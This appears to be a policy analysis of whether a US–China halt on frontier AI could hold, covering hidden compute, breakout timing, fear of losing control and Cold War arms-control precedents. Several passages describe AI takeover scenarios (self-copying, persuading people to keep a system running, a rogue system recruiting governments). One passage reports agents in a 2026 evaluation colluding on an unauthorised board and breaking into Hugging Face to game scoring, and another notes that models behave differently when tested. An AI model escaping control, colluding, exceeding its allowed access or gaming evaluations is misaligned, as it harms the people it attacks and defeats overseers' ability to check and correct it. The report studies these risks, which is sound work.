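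The AI Futures Project estimates that if China began a competent effort to divert chips a year before the deal, it could secure between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. In Plan A's covert-project branch, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents in a world with 200 million, about half of which do AI research. One reader calculated that this project would not reach superintelligence until about 2044, and asked why it needed more than ten years for work that a racing world would have finished in one. The reply was that progress depends mainly on compute, and the project has very little.

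Gan's rule of thumb, that research speed rises with the square root of compute, makes the reply look reasonable. If half the world's chips would do AI research in a race, the rule gives these times:

| Hidden chips, as a share of the world's | Speed, compared with a race | Time to make one year of race-speed progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 percent (Plan A's covert project) | 7 percent | 14 years |
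| 1.4 percent (top of the AI Futures Project's range) | 17 percent | 6 years |
| 3 percent (Epoch AI's middle estimate of smuggled chips) | 24 percent | 4 years |

These times are probably too long, because the leading company sets the pace of a race and no company has all the chips. If that company had a fifth of the world's research compute, the 14 years would fall to a little over six. The last row also shows why Plan A depends on counting chips early. A government that signed today without tracing the smuggled chips would face a hidden project several times faster than the one in the scenario.

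Better methods could shorten all these times. At the speed that Scher and colleagues give for H100s, a thousand hidden chips would need about 15 years to repeat a training run as large as the one Epoch estimates for Grok 4, and ten thousand would need a year and a half. If methods improved threefold each year, then after three years a thousand chips could do the same job in about seven months, and ten thousand could do it in about three weeks. These estimates leave out the experiments that come before a big run, and repeating an existing result is easier than going beyond it. Still, hidden chips that seem harmless when inspectors miss them may become dangerous as methods improve.

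Nobody knows how efficient AI methods could become. Another reader of Plan A noted that, by one common estimate, a human brain performs about a quadrillion operations a second. The hidden chips in the project's middle estimate, 1.5 million H100-equivalents, would match at least 1.5 million brains if somebody found methods as efficient as the brain's. Astral Codex Ten estimates that a project with 1.5 percent of the chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. It predicts that better chips and algorithms will eventually let a modest university computer train a dangerous system, after which no government could check another's compliance. It concludes that a halt should achieve its purpose within a decade or two.

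Detection may improve during a halt. The AI Futures Project expects that by 2040 lie detectors and new ways of auditing AI without exposing its contents would make governments very confident that no hidden project existed. If so, monitoring would get cheaper as the halt went on, and Gan's figures show how much that helps. But the lie detectors do not exist yet, and the limited time to answer cheating would apply from the day of signing.

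Countries outside the agreement could also use up the time available to respond. Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Finke considers an outsider that has just acquired enough chips to match the signatories and is starting to build a data centre to house them. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre is about four months, so he would let a signatory leave at four months' notice, which is shorter than the notice in most treaties. That is enough against a country that still has to build, but a signatory that broke out would already have its data centres running.

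### When the leader cheats

China would worry most about an American breakout. Gan's main example only assumes that one would take twelve months to become decisive, whenever it began. But American laboratories would also have more chips each year. They have nobody ahead of them to copy, so all their progress comes from their own research, which, unlike copying, speeds up as compute grows.

Gan therefore also treats the twelve months as a fixed amount of progress, equal to what the leader makes in its first twelve months at full speed. Making that much progress takes a year at the start of the halt, seven months after one year, and less than four after two. China's window is then always shorter than America's once the halt has begun, and the halt fails in month 12.4 instead of month 18.9. If an American breakout became decisive only at the end of the 18-month passage to superhuman science,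 China would have more time, and the halt would again fail in month 18.9.

Restarting in response to cheating is also worth less to China. If American inspectors catch a Chinese breakout in time, the United States restarts in the lead, but if Chinese inspectors catch an American one, China restarts even further behind than when it signed. The right to resume the race would be worth little to a country that accepted a halt because it expected to lose. China would also be at a disadvantage if both countries cheated. If each hid 1 percent of its chips, the American project would have at least five times as many as the Chinese one and, by the square-root rule, would work more than twice as fast.

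An American company might also break out without its government's knowledge. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers it plausible that a company would want secrecy if AI systems doing AI research could produce something extremely powerful within a few months. But there are reasons to think the secret would get out. Companies may need contact with customers to train the best models, Chinese intelligence would probably learn of the project anyway, and the number of people who could leak it grows with its importance. American newspapers and whistleblowers would also help China find out, and the United States would have no equivalent help in China.

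Beijing could not count on a leak arriving within four months, though. It would have good reason to ask for closer inspection of American data centres than of its own, or for a switch that could disable American chips without waiting for Washington to agree that anyone had cheated. American companies would resist both demands, since they have more secrets that an inspector could expose and more customers who might leave if a false alarm shut down their chips.

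## Whether shared fear of losing control makes the gap irrelevant

Calculations about how to detect and answer a breakout assume that a country could gain by breaking out, which some of the best-known advocates of a halt deny. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whichever country built it. If they are right, the American lead only means that the United States could cause this disaster sooner, and neither government has a reason to care how large the lead is.

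### Why the winner might win nothing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, see loss of control as the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, so a system whose goals differed from its makers' would have reason to seek both, even if it were not hostile. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite the physicist Stephen Hawking's example of people who build a hydroelectric dam and may flood an anthill without hating ants. They also doubt that anyone could switch the system off in time, since it could copy itself over the internet or persuade somebody to leave it running.

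The danger does not depend on which country's engineers lose control. The publisher Penguin describes superintelligence as "a global suicide bomb". In a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Bateman and Soares (2025) discussed how the United States, China and other countries should work together to stop it.

Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion without estimating how likely loss of control is. They argue that a system strong enough to overwhelm a great power's armed forces, as supporters of a race expect, would be just as dangerous to its owner if the owner lost control of it. It would also have to be stronger than every rival AI system, which is likely only if AI had been improving extremely fast, leaving researchers little time to work out how to control it. A race would make this worse by drawing people and compute away from that work.

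This is a strong argument against racing for a decisive advantage. It is weaker evidence that the gap is irrelevant, because Katzke and Futerman give both countries the same payoffs. Mutual restraint is worth 10 to each, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and being left behind 0. With those numbers, a country does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. A leading state that felt sure of controlling its own system would value racing alone at far more than 2.

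The premise is also in dispute. A review in Lawfare objected that Yudkowsky and Soares had not settled how hard it is to give an AI system the right goals, whether a system with the wrong ones would defeat humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Rendall and his co-authors take the danger seriously, but they say the likelihood of a superintelligence having the wrong goals is controversial.

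### How much fear is enough

Suppose the winner of a race loses control with probability *p*. Being ahead raises a country's chance of finishing first, but finishing first is better than finishing second only if the winner keeps control, which has probability 1 − *p*. The lead is worth nothing if *p* is 1, a tenth of what it would be with a safe technology if *p* is 0.9, and nine-tenths if *p* is 0.1. Many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 percent, according to Scher and colleagues. So a person can worry a great deal about AI and still have good reason to care who is ahead.

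A small chance of disaster can outweigh the prize if the disaster is bad enough. Scher and colleagues use this reasoning to call a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable. They point out that regulators, in the nuclear industry for example, take strict precautions against dangers that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

The model by Roussel and colleagues represents this judgment as *C*, which measures how bad losing control would be on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. With the values used earlier, including a 15 percent risk that a racing winner loses control, a mutual pause is stable at any gap if both governments put *C* above about 4.2. If both put it above about 18.7, each would pause at any gap even if its rival were racing.

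Between those two values, the gap still has some influence. At a *C* of 5, two nearly equal states can still get stuck in a race, but both pause once the gap exceeds about 0.08. Above a *C* of about 8.9, both pause at every gap, so the gap stops affecting the outcome well before *C* reaches 18.7.

These thresholds depend on how dangerous racing is. The same formulas, with everything else held constant, give:

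| Risk that a racing winner loses control | *C* above which a mutual pause can hold at any gap | *C* above which it is the only stable outcome at any gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| 15 percent | 4.2 | 8.9 |
| 50 percent | 1.0 | 73 |
| 100 percent | Any value | Any value |

The bottom row is Yudkowsky and Soares's case, where the gap has no effect. In the row above it, where racing carries an even chance of catastrophe, governments need much less fear to accept a mutual halt but far more to stop without one. This is because a state in this model goes faster by taking more risk, so a reckless state would almost certainly finish before a careful rival. Unless catastrophe is certain, then, greater danger makes an agreement more attractive but doesn't make it any easier for a government to stop first.

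### When one government is more afraid

Roussel and colleagues assume that both governments see the same danger, and they leave unequal beliefs to later work. But because each government compares its own fear with its own threshold, their formulas also apply when the two disagree about the danger. The table uses a gap of 0.1, a modest lead.

| *C* in the leading state | *C* in the trailing state | Stable outcome |
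|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Both pause |
| 1 | 5 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust |
| 5 | 1 | The leading state pauses and the trailing state races |
| 0 | 5 | Both race |
| 1 | 1 | Both race |

If only the trailing state is afraid, the race continues, because that state will not stop while the leader races, whereas a leader that is afraid alone may stop and let its rival catch up. A mutual pause needs a level of worry, *C*, of at least 0.4 in the leading state and 2.8 in the trailing one, so the threshold is about seven times as high for the trailing state.

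China may well fear losing control of AI less than the United States does. *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?* in The Week reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thinks Chinese leaders do not regard AI as a threat to humanity's existence. American companies already use AI to develop better AI, and some of their staff can imagine losing control of the process. Chinese companies have so little compute that this point looks a long way off for them. If Chan is right, the gap affects the fear itself, because the country further from the danger finds it easier to discount. Tighter export controls might then make China less worried about losing control but more worried about losing the race.

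Different terms could make a halt easier to accept. The table is based on the assumption that a pause preserves the lead. For both sides to accept a halt that ended in a tie, the leader would need to be more afraid than the trailing state. If Americans are the more worried party, a halt that let China catch up would match the two governments' fears better than a freeze in place would. Washington would also give up the most under those terms, and the more frightened party has less power to refuse.

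Some Americans suspect that Beijing understands this. Kat Cammack, a Republican congresswoman from Florida, wrote that China would be "perfectly happy to watch Washington scare America into slowing itself down". This is a reasonable warning about an unverified American pause, but it is not an objection to a halt with inspectors in Chinese data centres.

The danger might also stop being equally shared once a system had escaped. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who imagined a rogue superintelligence sending copies of itself to foreign governments with instructions and an offer to help them dominate the world. He thought it would choose governments with little to lose and a lot to gain. A country that had just lost the race would fit that description, and would be under pressure to accept help it would otherwise consider suicidal.

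### Fearing the rival more than the machine

A government can fear human extinction and still race if it fears its rival more. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to build a superintelligence and thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. The American government considers these outcomes equally bad, so it takes the smaller risk and builds the system.

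The decision depends on how the government ranks the two disasters. Suppose it thought extinction *k* times as bad as Chinese dominance, and gave China the same 10 percent chance of losing control. Building would cost it 0.1*k*. Holding back would cost

0.2 × (0.9 + 0.1*k*) = 0.18 + 0.02*k*

The two are equal when *k* is 2.25, so a government that thought extinction three times as bad as defeat would hold back even without an agreement. Arthur Compton, a physicist on the wartime atomic bomb project, saw a much larger difference between extinction and defeat. Discussing the possibility that the first test would ignite the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending the human race.

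The gap matters in this example because it affects the 20 percent chance of a Chinese superintelligence. Washington might put that chance at 5 percent and hold back if China were years behind, or at 60 percent and hurry if China were nearly level. A halt would lower the chance. Inspections would only have to bring it below 10 percent to change the decision of a government that considered the two disasters equally bad.

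Washington may also overestimate how likely China is to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet seem determined to race to build it.

### When fear weakens the threat to resume

Fear could also make a halt harder to enforce. In Gan's model, inspections deter cheating only if the other side would restart its own programme. A race has a 40 percent chance of ending in catastrophe in the main version. In the scenario behind Gan's other figures, the chance is 80 percent if both countries race from the first day and 2.3 percent if both keep to a 36-month pause. At 80 percent, the leading state would rather keep waiting than restart in response to a Chinese breakout.

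Gan's payoffs show why. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control of the future is worth 4, of which each would expect to win half in a race. Restarting costs an extra 0.6 in development spending. A restart pays if

(1 − *p*₂) × 2 > 0.6 + (*p*₂ − *p*₁)

where *p*₂ is the risk of catastrophe when both countries advance and *p*₁ the risk when only the cheater does. In the main version the left side is 1.2 and the right side 0.8. With *p*₂ at 80 percent the left side falls to 0.4, which is less than the development cost alone. A cheater who knew this would not be afraid of being caught, and no amount of inspection would help.

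Safety research during the pause would gradually make a race more survivable. The threat to restart becomes believable after 6.1 months, and the agreement can hold from then until month 10.4. After that, inspection fast enough to deter cheating costs more than the two governments would pay. If the chance that a race ends in catastrophe is much lower, at 28 percent, the threat is believable from the start, but the agreement lasts only until month 0.1 because avoiding the race is worth so little. Halving the monitoring cost would extend it to month 5.3.

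An agreement that nobody can enforce for its first six months may never begin. This problem arises only if a potential cheater thinks that advancing alone is fairly safe. Under Gan's payoffs, a successful breakout beats a halt with a 2.3 percent risk only if the cheater puts its own risk of catastrophe below about 29 percent. A government that accepted Yudkowsky and Soares's view would put that risk near 100 percent and would not be tempted to cheat. Enforcement is therefore hardest against a government that fears a race but trusts its own engineers to advance safely.

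Restarting is also the only punishment in the model. Scher and colleagues would instead rely on sanctions, visa bans and, as a last resort, disrupting the forbidden project. A frightened government could use these without joining a race it thought would probably be fatal, although disrupting a Chinese project would risk war.

### What the two governments seem to believe

Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. Policymakers got some experience of a lesser kind in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. METR, which investigated, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought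 they were mainly trying to work out how the evaluation was scored.

Rendall and colleagues cite reports of this incident as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward. The incident is a better reason for concern than a laboratory demonstration, since the target was real and the agents cooperated. But the agents were far from superintelligent, and a sceptic can blame the company for not isolating them properly. Testing may not settle the argument either, because advanced models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result. Two governments could therefore share all their testing methods and still disagree about the danger.

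The break-ins did little to change Trump's public stance. Mint's *America versus China* reports that in September he called the proposal to slow down a "sick conspiracy" against AI. Analysts at the research firm PitchBook described the companies' safety appeals as market tactics. That suspicion applies less easily to Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic and, according to Gulf News' *Who controls AI rules?*, accused the company of not acting responsibly.

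By late November Trump was calling AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that people had to watch, and he still opposed any global regulation that would "control or stifle" it, as VOA reported. His remark the same month that AI might be "too super" shows some unease, but it doesn't suggest he thinks losing control would be several times worse than winning would be good.

Bessent has been more consistent. He has called transparency between the two countries very important, and he negotiated the channel for reporting incidents. Yet in mid-September he said the United States needed more open-source models to compete with China, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Nobody can recall open models once people have downloaded them, so an official who mainly feared losing control would be unlikely to want more of them at the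 frontier.

Chinese officials talk more readily about keeping AI under control, in Xi's statements and in September's safety framework, even while they accuse the Americans of fear-mongering. But their warnings have not come with any limit on development. Chan thinks they are more worried that AI could help start a mass movement against the Communist Party. Censorship is a more obvious remedy for that than a halt at the frontier, which would do little because existing models can already write propaganda.

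Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing in September that there was "a growing need" for the two countries to cooperate on AI. This is probably the closest anyone near the Chinese government has come to acknowledging a shared danger, but he was asking for dialogue, not a halt.

Scientists have gone much further. In 2023, hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025, signed by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely. At an International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers agreed that no AI system should copy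 or improve itself without human approval. These statements show that experts in both countries can agree on the danger, but they are weak evidence of what either government believes.

The polls Roussel and colleagues collect were conducted in the United States from 2023 to 2025. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43 percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute survey, 64 percent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe. Respondents may still rank jobs or prices above these concerns when they vote. There is no comparable figure for China.

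Roussel and colleagues conclude from evidence like this that governments are taking the risk more seriously. They cite Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, the declaration that 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed at Britain's Bletchley Park that November, and the new government institutes for testing AI. The American part of that trend has since reversed. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the American institute became CAISI, which now also measures how far behind China is.

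Fear of losing control has therefore changed what officials in both countries talk about, but not what either government is willing to stop. The incident channel and the exchange of testing methods respond to the danger without slowing development. The American case against slowing down would also hold if fear grew considerably, because it rests on distrust of China. In September, David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, said the Soviet Union's promises could be checked but China's could not. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to the Associated Press.

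## What earlier arms control shows about unequal rivals

For most of the first 25 years of the Cold War, American officials did not think they could check Soviet promises either. They negotiated anyway, usually while well ahead, as the naval powers of the 1920s had done. Archives and historical research now show fairly well how these governments saw the gap with their rivals, why they accepted or refused limits, and whether those limits held.

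### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In June 1946 the United States had about nine atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed putting dangerous atomic work everywhere under an international authority. Under his plan, the United States would reduce its stock of bombs in stages, each after a further step in international control, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb.

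An earlier American draft had relied on openness and cooperation, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch added "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, with no veto in the Security Council, according to a history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's science information office. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported by telegram that Gromyko wanted an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones. *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (Press, 1946), a New Zealand newspaper report, quoted Gromyko as insisting on keeping the veto "in any circumstances".

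Baruch's sequence would have let the United States keep its bombs while inspectors gained access to the Soviet Union, whereas Gromyko's would have made it give up its lead before anyone could check whether Soviet scientists were building a bomb. On 31 December the commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the vote had no practical effect because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council.

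Cables from Stalin's files, discussed in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, help to distinguish the Soviet Union's public objection to the plan from its motive. Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov publicly condemned the plan as a device to preserve the American monopoly. A scientific adviser privately warned him that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject any verification, and Stalin then approved a proposal for permanent international control of atomic energy. But in August 1945 Stalin had already launched a crash programme to build the bomb. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb and had not expected President Truman to give up his either.

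The charge of lock-in may therefore have been sincere but not decisive, since Stalin would probably have refused fairer terms too. He expected the Soviet Union to catch up, and it did so in August 1949, when it tested its first bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a more hopeful reading by Boudreaux and colleagues, who contrast the Baruch Plan's failure as an inequitable scheme with the relative success of the later Non-Proliferation Treaty. The comparison is loose because that treaty was also unequal. It mainly restrained countries that had no bomb and left the great powers' arsenals alone.

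### Battleships by ratio, 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty is the clearest case of a trailing state accepting a lower limit. In November 1921, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), many of them still under construction, if the United States, Britain and Japan held their fleets to a ratio of 5:5:3. The final treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000.

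Japanese naval planners objected to 60 percent because they thought Japan needed 70 percent to defeat an American fleet that had crossed the Pacific. The navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, overruled them, partly because the navy was taking nearly a third of the national budget and the United States could outbuild Japan in an open race. In return for accepting 60 percent, Japan kept the new battleship *Mutsu*, and the Americans and British promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. Hughes had an advantage in the bargaining because American codebreakers had read Tokyo's instructions and knew that Japan would settle for 60 percent.

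The treaty contained no inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain that it did not need any because battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers would notice. The same governments discussed limits on aircraft and armies but agreed on none. A factory that built airliners could soon build bombers, and an inspector could hardly tell civilian production from military production.

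The limits on large warships held for over a decade, but the ratio became a grievance in Japan. In 1930 the London Naval Treaty gave Japan better terms for smaller ships, including equality in submarines, but many Japanese officers still thought their civilian leaders had betrayed the navy. A nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, that November. In 1934 Japan demanded an equal ceiling, the other powers refused, and it gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty at the end of 1936. Coe and Vaynman attribute the exit to political change in Japan. That is probably right, but the ratio gave the new leaders a popular reason to leave. The treaty let a member call a conference to reconsider the limits, but any change needed the others' agreement. Finke examined this treaty and about seven other agreements and found that none set out criteria for ending the whole agreement.

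### The test ban and the lead it was supposed to keep

In 1958 some American scientists argued for a halt to nuclear testing because the United States was ahead. The Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests, and Nikita Khrushchev announced that it would stop. He asked Washington and London to do the same, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The United States was about to begin a large series of its own, called Hardtack.

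A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe reported to the White House that the United States should be ahead in nearly all weight classes of nuclear weapon by the end of 1958, according to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003). President Eisenhower's science advisers thought that stopping nuclear tests after the Hardtack series would keep the United States technically superior for several years, and that nothing else could, according to a declassified history in an archive run by the rights group ICAAD. The government had reason to think its advantage was temporary. In November 1957 the Gaither Panel, an expert group, had told Eisenhower that the American strategic position would be strongest over the next two or three years, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume III*.

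Opponents of a halt drew the opposite conclusion from the same lead. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, and senior Pentagon officials said the United States needed more tests to stay ahead. Edward Teller, who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued that the Soviets could cheat by muffling underground explosions. Even Bethe's panel could not agree whether a halt would be a net military advantage, and it expected Soviet weapons to improve somewhat through leaks and espionage, according to a record published by the Office of the Historian. Eisenhower sided with the scientists. He told Strauss that the commission's position "offered no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future".

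All three nuclear powers rushed through extra tests in September and October 1958, then stopped. The moratorium lasted until 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing during the Berlin crisis. The two sides carried out more than 200 tests in 1961 and 1962. One Soviet test, at about 58 megatons, was the largest explosion ever, so the moratorium had not locked in the American lead in every respect.

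Talks about permanently banning nuclear tests broke down over inspections. The Americans first asked for 20 a year at the sites of suspicious tremors, then came down to eight or ten, and President Kennedy would have considered five or six. The Soviets offered two or three. Khrushchev explained in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Inspections would have shown the Americans how far behind the Soviets were, which gave the trailing state an extra reason to refuse them.

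In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara* (1963), the Joint Chiefs, the heads of the American armed forces, objected to a nuclear test ban and disputed the claim that it would let the United States keep its superiority. They wrote that the Soviets already led in very large bombs and could test small ones below the threshold of detection, while the United States would obey the treaty.

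By then the United States had far more warheads than the Soviet Union. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the Senate that the American stockpile numbered in the tens of thousands, and Time's *The Atomic Arsenal* put it at about 33,000. Later estimates put the Soviet stockpile at roughly 4,000. McNamara called the treaty "a product of Western strength", but according to Time, General Thomas Power of the Strategic Air Command doubted that the United States would keep its superiority under it.

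The three governments settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, which banned tests in the air, under water and in space. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. The treaty dealt with fallout, which harmed the tester's own citizens as well as everyone else's. One American study, completed in 2001, linked fallout to perhaps 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. The fear of fallout is the nearest historical parallel to a shared fear of losing control of AI. The governments gave up the kind of test that endangered everybody but kept competing through underground tests. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty made it easier for the superpowers to develop weapons, because underground testing became routine. The Soviet Union could sign while it was far behind because the treaty did not stop it from catching up.

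### Near parity, 1964 to 1987

In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson proposed freezing the number of missiles and bombers on each side, with inspections. The United States had over 800 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and the Soviet Union had about 200. Coe and Vaynman note in their appendix that the Soviets rejected both the inspections and the freeze, which would have left them behind in numbers. American officials were privately relieved that the Soviets refused inspections, because they did not want Soviet visitors in American missile factories.

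By 1972 the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in missile launchers, and the two countries signed SALT I, the first agreement to limit strategic weapons. They reached it partly because American satellites could now count silos and submarines. The satellites could not count the missiles inside, so the negotiators limited launchers instead, which the satellites could check without inspectors.

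| In 1972 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Most submarine missile launchers allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Strategic warheads, approximately | 5,700 | 2,500 |

The Americans accepted fewer launchers because they had more bombers and could put several separately targeted warheads on one missile, and the agreement limited neither. In 1970 the two sides had discussed a ban on multiple warheads. The Americans, who were well into their flight tests, wanted to forbid testing and deployment and to send inspectors. The Soviets, who had not started testing, wanted to forbid production and deployment but allow tests. Each proposal would have stopped the competition at a point that suited the side making it.

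The American lead in multiple warheads did not last. The Soviets tested their own in 1973, and their larger missiles could eventually carry more warheads. In 1974 Henry Kissinger, who had led the American side, said he wished he had thought harder about a world in which both countries had these weapons. Senator Henry Jackson had objected to the unequal launcher numbers, and Congress had asked that no future treaty leave the United States with lower levels than the Soviet Union. The next agreement, in 1974, limited each side to 2,400 launchers.

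SALT I came with a second agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against missiles. Maurer (2018) argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that governments have sought arms control for disarmament, for stability and for advantage, and that the Nixon administration combined all three in that treaty. This helps explain how unequal rivals can agree. Some officials in a government may back a treaty because they think it preserves a lead, while others back it because they think it makes war less likely.

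Even when the two superpowers' arsenals were roughly equal, Americans disagreed about whether a freeze would leave the United States behind. In the early 1980s a popular movement in the United States called for both superpowers to freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. In June 1982 several hundred thousand people, perhaps a million, marched for it in New York. President Ronald Reagan said that the Soviet Union had a definite margin of superiority, and that a freeze would make it permanent and reward the Soviet build-up. The Soviet Union did have more ICBMs, 1,398 to 1,052, with more than twice as many warheads on them. The United States had more warheads on submarines and bombers, and by most counts more strategic warheads altogether. Supporters of the freeze counted the whole arsenal, while Reagan stressed the land-based missiles that could destroy American silos.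 The Soviet advantage he described came largely from multiple warheads, which SALT I had not limited. In August 1982 the House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes. It passed a weaker one the next year, but the Senate voted it down.

In the one clear case where the side with more weapons gave up more, both sides eliminated that whole class of weapon. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The Soviets had refused such a deal in 1981, when only they had modern missiles of this kind in Europe, and accepted it after the Americans had deployed their own. Inspection also became easier. Coe and Vaynman describe a sensor at the factory gate that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

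### China from behind

China was the trailing state in most of its arms control dealings. The Kennedy administration wanted a test ban partly to stop China from getting the bomb, or at least to isolate it. It instructed its negotiator, Averell Harriman, to ask whether Moscow might act jointly against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev did not take up the hint. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their shared dominance, and Beijing saw it the same way.

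China refused to sign the 1963 test ban treaty, which it called a fraud, and proposed instead that every country destroy all its nuclear weapons. Gromyko had made a similar offer in 1946, when the Soviet Union was also behind. A call for abolition lets a trailing government support disarmament without accepting a freeze. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and tested in the atmosphere another 22 times by 1980.

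China also stayed out of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, arguing that the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to protect a monopoly. Yet the treaty gave China a privileged place, because it recognised any country that had tested a bomb before 1967 as a nuclear-weapon state. China joined in 1992, when it had a working arsenal and the treaty mainly restrained others. A country that sees a rule as locking in its rivals' lead may see it quite differently once it has the capability the rule denies to others.

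China kept testing about twice a year during the negotiations for a comprehensive test ban from 1994 to 1996. It carried out its last test on 29 July 1996, announced a moratorium and signed the treaty that September. By then it had tested 45 times, while the United States had tested more than 1,000 times. China therefore accepted a large permanent gap in test experience, but only after it had finished the series it wanted. Neither country has ratified the treaty.

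China has refused three-way talks on the same reasoning. In 2020, the Trump administration wanted China to join its arms talks with Russia. China had between 200 and 350 warheads at the time, and the United States had about 3,800 in its military stockpile. Fu Cong, China's arms control chief, replied that China would gladly take part if the Americans came down to its level. When Trump raised the idea again in August 2025, China's foreign ministry called it neither reasonable nor realistic. By then, independent estimates put the Chinese arsenal at about 600 warheads and growing. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026. China therefore now faces two rivals with no agreed limit on their strategic weapons.

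### Parity, lock-in and timing

| Proposal | Size of the lead | Effect on the gap | Answer of the state that saw itself behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | American monopoly | Kept it until controls were in place | Refused |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 5 to 3 | Fixed it | Accepted with compensation, left after 1936 |
| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | About 8 to 1 in warheads | Left it free to change | Soviet Union signed, China refused |
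| Missile freeze, 1964 | About 4 to 1 in ICBMs | Fixed it | Refused |
| SALT I, 1972 | Mixed | Fixed launchers, left warheads free | Both signed |
| Nuclear freeze, 1982 | Disputed | Fixed it | Reagan refused |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | Over 20 to 1 in tests | Fixed it | China signed after a last series |

The evidence that parity helps rivals reach agreement is modest. The superpowers first limited their strategic weapons when they were roughly level, and Congress then made equal numbers a condition of any further agreement. But the 1982 dispute shows that whether two sides are roughly equal depends partly on what people count. Estimates of the AI gap differ at least as much as those counts did, so a government could sincerely believe that a freeze would lock in its rival's advantage even when the two were nearly even.

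States that say a halt would lock in a rival's lead usually refuse it, but there are exceptions. Japan in 1922 is the best historical evidence that a trailing state might welcome a halt as relief, because it expected to lose the race and received something for stopping. The Soviet Union, which refused limits in 1946 and 1964, correctly expected to catch up. For both countries, the balance they expected mattered more than the current one. An AI halt with unequal limits would probably also need to compensate the trailing state. A right to ask for new limits might not stop a later government from campaigning against the existing ones, since such a right did not keep Japan in the naval treaty.

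The timing of nuclear test halts caused trouble on both sides. American scientists wanted to stop testing just after an American series, and Khrushchev offered to stop just after a Soviet one. China did the same in 1996. If these precedents are a guide, setting a date for an AI halt would set off a rush to finish training runs before it, and each government would suspect the other of choosing the date to suit itself.

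Political scientists have a general account of why a country might refuse a deal that benefits it. In 1988 Joseph Grieco proposed that a state values an agreement at

U = V − k(W − V)

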